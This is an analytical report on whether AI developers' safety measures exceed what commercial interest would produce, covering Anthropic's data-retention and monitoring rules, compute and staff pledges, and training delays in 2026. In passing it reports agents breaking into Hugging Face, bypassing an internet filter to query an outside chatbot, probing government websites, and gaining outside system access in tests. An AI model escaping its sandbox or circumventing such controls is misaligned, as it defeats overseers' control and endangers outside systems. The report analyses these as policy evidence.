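Retention partly benefits the customers themselves. As ai.rud.is notes, the risk report describes attackers who use a stolen account or access key against the customer that owns it. Anthropic says it caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests. A business might pay for that protection. Retention can also help a developer catch rivals that copy its models, as Anthropic accused Moonshot of doing.

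These motives would lead a profit-seeking company to offer monitoring to customers who want it and to refuse to waive data retention for buyers it doesn't know. They don't explain why it would keep the data of a well-known bank that has asked it not to. The compulsory part of the rule is therefore the most likely to go beyond what the company would do for commercial reasons.

Fear of lawsuits might partly explain why Anthropic keeps the data. If a criminal used Fable 5 to attack a hospital, Anthropic could use the records to show a court that it had looked for misuse, or to stop the attack before the damages grew. Anthropic has not given this as a reason, but a company would gain little by saying so.

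Stored data creates legal risks too, because hackers can steal it and courts can demand it. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their data. A company concerned only with liability might reasonably prefer to keep nothing, so concern about liability could have pushed Anthropic either toward keeping data or away from it.

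EFS may suit a cautious lawyer better than the June rule did. The software still scans for attacks, but Anthropic no longer holds the conversations, and the customer's own security team has to deal with the alerts. No court has decided who would be responsible if that team ignored an alert.

### Did competition soften the rule?

Work on EFS began long before OpenAI's post, although Anthropic announced it only 13 days afterward, which makes it look as though a rival forced the change. Eight members of a financial-industry security group spent months on the design, according to Help Net Security. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that an Anthropic employee described the system publicly the day after OpenAI's post, when more than 100 customers were already involved.

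Customers' legal duties alone could have caused this part of the change. A law firm that can't let an outside company hold its clients' papers can't use Fable 5 under the June rule, even if every other developer has the same rule. Anthropic would lose that sale even without competition, so it would still have a reason to look for another design.

Competition is a better explanation for the temporary exception. Anthropic said in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that eligible customers would get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. This required no new monitoring technology, because Anthropic only had to stop insisting on retention. It could have kept the rule until November, but those customers could already get zero retention from OpenAI. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention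 Policy After Customer Pushback* notes, so it had another reason to avoid losing large customers that autumn.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* restricts the exception mainly to customers' internal business applications and lets Anthropic withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Filters that check each request as it arrives also stayed on. But for up to twelve weeks before the public beta, eligible customers could use the models without the cross-request checks that Anthropic had called necessary in June.

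### Does the new system protect as well?

| Arrangement | Who keeps the data | What the software checks | Who can review a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June rule | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Patterns across requests | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Temporary zero retention | Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners | Each request alone | No one at Anthropic |
| EFS with customer storage | The customer | Patterns across requests | The customer's staff |

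EFS may protect customers against stolen passwords at least as well as the June rule, because the customer's own security team knows which employees are on holiday and which projects are real, and wants to catch the thief.

EFS probably protects outsiders less than the June rule. Suppose an employee uses Fable 5 to break into a competitor's computers. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could read the flagged conversation. Under EFS, the employer's security team reviews it and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The employer might prefer to handle it quietly, or might have ordered the attack. Anthropic sees the category of harm and the status of the case, but can't read the conversation to check the customer's report.

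Attacks that use several customers' accounts may also be harder to detect once each customer stores its data separately under its own keys. Anthropic says in its announcement that detection depends on comparing accounts, but it doesn't explain how the software would compare accounts belonging to different companies.

There is also little public evidence of how well the June rule worked. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The rule may have deterred attackers, or the models' other safeguards may have stopped them. The report also describes only selected cases, and Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when that period ended.

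A weaker check could catch more attackers if more customers accept it. Suppose 100 companies each have one attacker using their accounts. The June rule catches 90% of the attackers at companies that accept it, but only 60 companies do, so it catches 54. EFS catches 80%, and 95 companies accept it, so it catches 76. This comparison assumes that the companies that refuse buy an equally capable model from a developer that checks each request alone. Carbon regulators use the term "leakage" for a similar problem, in which a project cuts emissions in one place and they rise in another. If the other model is much less capable, the attackers who move to it can do less damage, and the stricter June rule might have prevented more harm even with fewer customers.

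## Reserving compute and staff for safety

A promise to give a fixed share of computing power, or compute, to safety research is hard for outsiders to check. They would need to compare the promise with the amount delivered, and then with what the company would have spent anyway. Companies publish few such figures, and the ones they do publish measure different things.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

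In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over the next four years. This research aims to ensure that AI systems act as their developers intend even when they are far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team.

The words "by then" matter because AI companies add chips quickly. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips when it makes such a promise and reserves 20,000 of them. If its chip count doubles every year, it will have 800,000 three years later, and the reserved chips will make up only 2.5%. The developer will have kept its promise, but a reader who remembers only "20%" will overestimate the reserved share by a factor of eight.

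Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never fulfilled the promise. One source said a lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and five people familiar with its work supported his account. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it.

Most of this evidence comes from unnamed sources and a departing manager, and OpenAI has published no record of the chips it assigned. The promise covered four years, so slow delivery in the first ten months did not by itself break it. But once OpenAI dissolved the team, outsiders had nobody to ask about the rest of the promised compute.

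In the summer of 2024, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, as Windows Central reported in *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. This pledge is much easier to satisfy than the earlier wording, because "safety efforts" could include filters that stop a chatbot from insulting customers, which OpenAI would pay for without a pledge.

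The shortage is still useful evidence for the cost test. If OpenAI withheld chips from the team because its products needed them, the commercial baseline for this research was well below 20%, and keeping the original promise would have gone beyond what was commercially justified. Office politics might also explain the shortage. Fortune's sources said it worsened after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, and Sutskever had voted to fire him.

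### What the 2026 percentages measure

Companies and outside researchers published several new figures in 2026. Each one divides a different quantity by a different total.

| Figure | What it counts | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Compute for safety work | Compute used for AI research in one week |
| Anthropic, 12% | Compute for safety work | Compute used for research that AI carried out itself |
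| OpenAI, 5 to 10% | Compute moved to safety work | OpenAI's compute |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Extra compute for monitoring | Compute cost of the work monitored |
| Glass.ai, about 3% | Safety staff | Estimated employees of four companies |

Anthropic published its two figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The sample week was 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

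The 6% is a share of research compute, so it leaves out the compute that serves customers. One outside estimate puts research at roughly 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If research also used 60% of the compute itself, safety work would take 3.6% of the total. This distinction can get lost in press reports. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the figures as 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources" and says these resources went to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work.

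OpenAI's 5 to 10% is the share it shifted to safety, not the total share it devotes to safety. A company that went from 1% to 8% would report a seven-point shift, while one that had always devoted 15% would report none. Altman also said in August that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute", as quoted by thezvi. To judge additionality, an analyst would need to know how much safety work OpenAI was doing before the shift and how long the shift lasted.

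OpenAI began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). If that work uses 15% of the company's compute, monitoring adds 3% to the company's total compute cost.

A single company could truthfully report almost any of these percentages. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them for research, including 3,600 for safety research. It uses another 3,000 to monitor work that runs on 15,000 chips. The company can say that monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for that work, that safety takes 6% of its research compute, or that safety research takes 3.6% of all its compute. OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so ranking one above the other would be meaningless.

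### What the company gives up

OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, so the company initially bears the cost, although customers may get less service when chips are short. The break-in had already given OpenAI commercial reasons to tighten its controls, so not all of the 20% can count as going beyond what it would have done for commercial reasons.

A company may lose little by making a large cut in one model's compute if it can use the chips for other models. When OpenAI moved work on GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments in August, the number of chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in a week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

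Those three numbers are enough to work out the total. Let A be the chips that Astra-class models had before the change, and O the chips that other models had:

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI gave up the difference in value between the Astra work it postponed and the work that replaced it. That loss could be large if Astra was its most important project, but it can't be measured by counting chips.

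### Counting safety staff

Staff numbers are even less certain, because outsiders have had to compile them. A Bloomberg columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI after the companies declined to provide figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint, which carried the column in March 2026.

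The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. But it would have missed anyone whose safety work left no public trace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but again gave no numbers. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work is part of all its key teams.

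Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but it makes a pledge about staff almost impossible to test. If every engineer who fixes a fault counts as safety staff, the company can meet a staffing target without hiring anyone. Glass.ai's definition has a similar problem because it includes keeping AI tools secure and protecting users' mental health, which a company would partly pay for anyway to keep customers and avoid lawsuits.

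Measuring compute and counting staff can also give opposite impressions of the same research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine AI agents ran a safety research project from start to finish. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents used about $18,000 of compute over 800 combined hours and closed 97% of the performance gap they were given, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

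An $18,000 expense is too small to notice in a company's accounts, and a staff count would leave out the nine agents. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and the result may not carry over to problems where success is harder to score. But as agents do more research, a fixed number of safety staff will become a worse measure of how much safety work a company does.

### Safety research that also sells

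Even a perfect count of safety research would overstate how much companies do beyond their commercial interests, because some of the research improves products. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so developers would now use it without a pledge.

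Delaney and colleagues looked for three returns from safety research: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Sorted roughly by these returns, the 80 papers in their survey of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fall into the following groups.

| Commercial return | Research areas (papers) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Human feedback (31), robustness (10) | 41 |
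| Mixed | Interpretability (19), safety evaluations (9), honesty (3), unlearning dangerous skills (2), controlling untrusted models (0) | 33 |
| Weak | Power-seeking (3), safety by design (2), deliberately misaligned test models (1), safety among many interacting AIs (0) | 6 |

About half the papers are in areas with a strong commercial return, and 7.5% are in areas with a weak one. The boundaries between these areas are rough. Interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, earns little from customers today but might help a company comply with rules that require explainable decisions. Research on human feedback also includes work with less immediate value, such as having two AI systems argue while a human judges. Delaney and colleagues thought this technique was too undeveloped to help the systems then on sale.

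They expected companies' incentives to remain weak in three areas: safety by design, deliberately misaligned test models, and safety among many interacting AIs. Safety by design tries to build systems with formal guarantees about their behaviour. The misaligned test models are small demonstrations of faults such as deception, on which researchers can test remedies. A pledge to fund any of these areas would be more likely to go beyond the commercial baseline than a pledge to fund "safety research" in general.

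The three companies had published no papers on controlling untrusted models by July 2024, but some of the incentives have since changed. OpenAI now pays a 20% surcharge to monitor its riskiest work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and it screens every action before an agent takes it. A company that relies on so many agents has a commercial reason to do basic monitoring, because it needs to stop them from damaging its own systems. Stronger protection for outsiders may still go beyond what it would do for commercial reasons.

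Safety among interacting AIs may be following the same path, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked as a group. Testing for dangerous abilities also seems to have become more prominent. In the 2024 survey, interpretability papers outnumbered evaluation papers by about two to one. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 39 posts from the team that stress-tests its models, 35 from its interpretability team and 50 from its alignment team. The comparison is loose, because blog posts aren't papers and the page covers one company over a different period.

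### How a 10% share shrinks

Suppose a developer reports that safety work uses 10% of its compute. An analyst with full access to its plans estimates how much of each kind of work the developer would have done anyway. The figures in the table are invented and are percentages of the developer's total compute.

| Work | Reported as safety | Would happen anyway | Additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
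| Robustness | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Interpretability | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Deception and power-seeking | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 10.0 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

Excluding work the company would have done for commercial reasons reduces the 10% share to 3.1%. Deception and power-seeking, the smallest budget line, accounts for more than a quarter of that remainder, and the largest line accounts for almost none of it. A rival that reports a 5% share but spends it all on deception and interpretability could easily be doing more safety work that its customers would never have paid for.

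The result depends heavily on how much of the human feedback work the developer would have done anyway. If that share is 70% instead of 90%, the additional part of the human feedback line rises from 0.4 to 1.2 and the total from 3.1 to 3.9. Even the company's own researchers might differ by that much in their estimates of the share, because they might disagree about why they ran an experiment.

Anthropic's rule for its 6% removes many of the doubtful cases by counting work that serves safety and capability equally as capability work. But the rule classifies work by its purpose, while the cost test depends on whether the company would have paid for it anyway. A project aimed entirely at stopping prompt injection counts as safety work under the rule, even though customers want it badly. The rule can also exclude work the company would not otherwise have paid for, such as an expensive oversight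 experiment that also happened to improve the model.

### Customers or capability research

Extra safety compute has to come from somewhere. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the choice between taking it from customers and taking it from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. In the model, x, s and i are the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers:

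x + s + i = 1

The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Total compute doubles every six months, and at full speed the developer needs 18 months to go from automating its own programming to building AI that outperforms top human experts. Capability research has diminishing returns, so halving its share extends this period by about four months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the monthly chance of a catastrophe:

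monthly hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model for another month, and k is the danger of each step to a more capable one. Both depend on the model's capability. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each step, but it also exposes the developer to h for longer. In this mathematical model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so tripling the share of compute reserved for safety speeds up that learning by only about 37%.

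A regulator then sets the shares to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months or making customers lose more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Customers lose service immediately if the compute comes from them, and if it comes from research, they wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when the research finishes.

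The table shows how much hazard each source removes per unit of service lost. Which source does better on this measure depends on how many of those chips can serve customers afterwards.

| Customers' share of compute after research finishes | Customers give up compute | Capability research gives up compute |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (all the freed chips can serve them) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (none of them can) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

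Taking compute for safety from customers and taking it from research are equally good options when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute. Above that share, customers lose more from delay than from giving up compute now. Below it, some of the compute should come from research as well.

Customer funding alone can support a constant safety share of 14.8% instead of 5%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Concentrating the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early also reduces later risk. The 75% is a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate. If the starting probability is 25% instead, early safety work lowers it to about 14%, and the break-even point stays the same.

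The answer about where extra safety compute should come from varies more from case to case. Capability research becomes the better source in every case once it takes more than 64% of compute at the start. According to Gan, Anthropic's share registration shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. Those figures suggest that the extra compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

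The conclusion also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of the service supplied, a power of 0.5. If extra service loses value more slowly, with a power of 0.75, customers are the cheaper source in both rows of the table, and if it loses value faster, with a power of 0.25, research is. The correct power can't be determined from the sales figures in the model.

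The developer in Gan's model has no aims of its own and follows the regulator's split, so the model can't show what a company would do without a pledge. It does help with the cost test by showing that the cost depends on where the compute comes from as well as on the percentage. Taking ten thousand chips from customers reduces this month's sales, while taking them from research delays the next model. Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply and that it was "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company values research compute at more than the revenue it would earn from customers. If so, measuring the cost of safety compute by lost sales would understate what Anthropic gives up.

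Gan's model also suggests that the classification problem matters. Gan tested rules that a regulator would have to fix before knowing how well safety research works. With the 11.5% limit and all freed chips able to serve customers, the worst mistake from fixing a rule this early raised the probability of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points. Learning in advance whether safety work also advances capability would remove that increase, but learning whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

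### What a cost disclosure would need

No developer yet publishes the accounts needed for the cost test. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said only that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, as Wang and Soni reported. In its later registration statement, it said it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic based its 6% figure on a best-effort labelling of a single week.

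A usable disclosure would report amounts as well as percentages, for a full year before the pledge and every year after it. The invented entries below are in millions of chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour.

| Entry | Year before the pledge | First year of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 50 | 100 |
| Serving customers | 20 | 40 |
| Capability research | 25 | 48 |
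| Safety research with little commercial use | 1 | 3 |
| Safety research that also improves products | 3 | 4 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 5 |
| Safety compute promised | None | 10 |
| Safety compute that research teams requested | 5 | 11 |

The developer could announce that compute for safety research and monitoring rose from 5 million to 12 million chip-hours, exceeding its promise of 10 million. But the separate figures show that monitoring accounts for more than half of the increase, and the company may need monitoring to run its own agents safely. Compute for safety research grew from 4 million to 7 million chip-hours, while its share of all compute fell from 8% to 7%. The research teams had asked for 11 million. Outsiders learned about this kind of gap at OpenAI only when people left.

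The line for research with little commercial use is the most likely to include work the company would not have done without the pledge. It tripled from 1 million to 3 million while total compute doubled. Growth alone would explain an increase to 2 million, so the pledge likely accounts for at most the remaining 1 million. A rival's accounts for the same two years would show whether such work was growing as fast elsewhere.

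The disclosure should also include a rule for sorting projects, written before the year begins, and a few examples of hard cases. Companies should report staff hours and pay for each research line, since some of the least commercial work uses little compute. They should say which budget the chips or people came from. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether engineers transferred to safety projects are doing new work or the same work under a new label.

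Someone outside the company then has to check the labels. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have the evaluators monitor figures such as the 6%. It acknowledges that developers have no standard method for producing these figures. The evaluators could start by comparing the safety accounts with the budgets managers approved. If a manager justified a project by the sales it would bring, the company shouldn't count it as a cost of keeping its pledge.

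## Delaying the training of new models

A promise to delay training the next model seems less likely to pay for itself than any other safety measure. Red-teaming improves a product and security protects it, but a model that doesn't exist yet earns nothing. If a delay brings the developer no benefit besides safety, it resembles destroying industrial waste gases, where the carbon tests worked best. But OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training in 2026, and their decisions suggest that a delay can cost less and bring more benefit than it first appears.

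### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some training after its agents had caused trouble. In August 2026, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, it said it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

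On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

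A developer concerned only with profit would have had good reasons to pause too. An agent that escapes from a training run might also escape while working for a customer, and a second break-in would have made any lawsuit over the first much harder to defend. Most of these pauses therefore belong in the commercial baseline. Some of the paused time may still go beyond that baseline, because a less careful company could have applied a quick fix and restarted within days, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how long the necessary repairs took.

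### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said that no incident prompted its own delay. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

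The company used the time to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work, mainly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and running finished models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. The model may still do safety and security research in that time if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. He proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days,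 and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to commercial pressure.

Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) treats this as the same delay, but neither account settles whether it was. The prospectus also described tests in which four models had gained access to outside computer systems, after which Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore had recent experience of the consequences of careless training, even if no incident prompted this delay.

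One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. Some of the company's work fits either explanation. For example, Anthropic is revising its pretraining data to improve alignment, but any developer would check its data before a run that can take months. Internal records could show whether the delay was deliberate, meaning that the chips and data were ready in November and managers still held the run back.

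### What six weeks cost

Anthropic's revenue sets an upper limit on the direct sales it could have lost from the delay. An analyst at GF Securities estimated that annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. At $89.1 billion a year, the company would earn about $1.7 billion a week, or $10.3 billion in six weeks. The delay must have cost far less than that in direct sales, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

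New models matter a great deal to Anthropic's sales. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports from the prospectus that models less than six months old supplied more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. Many of those customers had only switched from an older Claude model to a newer one, so the company would lose less than 80% of its revenue without a new model. The loss from a delay is the difference between what the new model would have earned and what customers spend on the old ones in the meantime.

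Nobody outside Anthropic knows that difference. The estimate below assumes the new model would raise weekly revenue by 10%, 20% or 40%. It also assumes research during the delay makes up for some of the lost time, since Anthropic can test ideas on small models then and spend less time on them later.

| | Low cost | Middle | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue from the new model | 10% | 20% | 40% |
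| Revenue lost per week | $171 million | $343 million | $685 million |
| Weeks recovered by continued research | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Weeks lost | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total revenue lost | $0.34 billion | $1.37 billion | $4.11 billion |
| Commercial return from the delay | $0.37 billion | $0.59 billion | $1.03 billion |

The last row covers two ways the delay might benefit Anthropic financially. If a theft of the weights would reduce Anthropic's market value of $1.42 trillion by 1%, and the delay makes a theft one percentage point less likely, that reduction in risk is worth $142 million. The alignment work might also reduce by ten percentage points the chance that Anthropic has to shelve the finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If shelving it would set Anthropic back 13 weeks, that is worth another $446 million in the middle case.

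On these assumptions, the delay costs Anthropic a net $0.78 billion in the middle case and $3.1 billion in the high case. In the low case it roughly breaks even, so a company that cared only about profit might also have delayed training. The first week or two of delay probably pays for itself in all three cases, because the most urgent security repairs come first.

The table counts lost revenue but not the costs that Anthropic would save by selling less. Those savings may be small, because Anthropic has committed to spend at least $417 billion on renting chips and servers, however its business performs. But it can use the chips reserved for pretraining in other ways during the delay. If customers paid $50 million a week for that capacity, Anthropic would recover $300 million. The total loss would be larger if Anthropic never made up the lost time, because every later model would also be late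 and the loss would recur with each launch.

The biggest uncertainty is what rivals do. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks, and one with a one-month lead would fall behind. If 5% of Anthropic's revenue then went to a rival for a year, the loss would be about $4.5 billion, more than three times the middle estimate.

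Customers can leave quickly because most of them pay by use, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* explains. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to models that had fallen behind in practical quality, and also mentions the data retention rule and seasonal demand. But even 45% is fast growth for one quarter, so falling behind for a while was far from ruinous. Customers can also come back, and none of the three leading American companies has held first place for long.

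Anthropic knew about this risk when it chose to wait. It warned investors in the prospectus that such precautions might make it lose ground to its rivals and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This warning is better evidence for the cost test than Amodei's later description of the delay, although a prospectus also lists unlikely risks.

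### The price of a 14-day wait

The 14-day rule is much cheaper than a two-week halt, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did. Over 14 days the company then loses

14 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 2.3 days

of progress. A wait of 60 days would cost 10 days and one of 90 days would cost 15. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day rule would cost seven days.

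A delay therefore sets a company back further as AI does more of the research. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to AI itself. Anthropic also told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI, thezvi reports. A rule that delays each model by two days today could become a serious sacrifice within a few years.

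Part of the wait has a commercial purpose, since a developer needs time to check that a new model won't damage the developer's own systems. If those checks would take ten days anyway, only the last four days of a fourteen-day wait can go beyond what the developer would do for commercial reasons.

### A 16% rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports that the rise added $190 billion to the company's market value, and that some in the market thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company. If investors rewarded the delay, it may have been worth many times what it cost.

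Checking this requires an event study, like the ones on AI incidents. The abnormal return for a single day, AR, is

AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. The analyst estimates α, the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β, its usual response to the market, from many earlier days, often 100 or more. The analyst also needs to know when investors learned the news, and there must be no other important news about the company that day.

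Anthropic had been on the stock market for only 11 days. It had five close-to-close daily returns before the announcement, far too few to estimate α and β reliably. The market's overall movement matters less here. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) gives the Nasdaq's rise that day as 1.45%. With α at zero, the abnormal return is 14.4% if β is 1 and 13.0% if β is 2.

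The share's own volatility is a bigger problem.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November | First day's close | $97.17 |
| 25 November | Lowest price | $73.85 |
| 27 November | Close | $91.88 |
| 30 November | Close, day of the announcement | $106.45 |
| 3 December | Record high | $122.18 |

The shares had risen 11% on the Friday before the announcement, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* describes a six-session rally that continued to 3 December. Five daily returns are too few to show whether the standard deviation of the share's normal daily return is closer to 4% or 8%. An abnormal return of 14.4% is 1.8 standard deviations from zero if the figure is 8%, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but 3.6 if it is 4%, which easily passes.

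Other news may also have contributed to the rise. MarketBeat mentions the higher revenue estimate and the company's addition to a stock index that many funds copy. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4% that day, so investors were buying other AI companies too. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Some investors probably also thought the shares were cheap after the previous week's fall. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article for German investors, concludes that nobody can prove the essay caused the rise.

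Even a rise caused entirely by the essay might have little to do with the delay. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News. Investors in Anthropic could have read that passage as good news about its products. They could also have liked his proposal for rules that would slow its rivals. Minute-by-minute prices might show whether the shares jumped when the essay appeared, but not which part of it investors liked. And if the October prospectus described the same delay, the share price already reflected much of that news.

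If the delay caused the whole rise, that would count against additionality, because a profit-seeking company would choose a measure that increases its value by $190 billion even without a pledge. Anyone who cites the rise as proof that safety is profitable is also arguing that the delay belongs in the commercial baseline. The rise would still be poor evidence of Anthropic's motives, since managers chose the delay before they knew how investors would react.

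A fall in the share price would have shown at most that investors expected the delay to be expensive, not that a pledge caused the delay. The middle estimate of lost revenue equals about ten cents a share, which is too small for any event study to detect in a share that moved by $14.57 in a day. The carbon tests have the same problem with large power projects, where ordinary price swings hide the income from credits.

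### Whether the proposals protect Anthropic

Critics see a different commercial benefit. They think Anthropic is asking for rules that would protect its position, and that the delay helps it win support for them. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that rules suited to companies with many lawyers let incumbents write them and shut others out. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, claims that the outside organisations enforcing such rules would have close ties to Anthropic. Similar suspicions predate the essay. Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and Scientific American then reported that sceptics saw such statements as business strategy.

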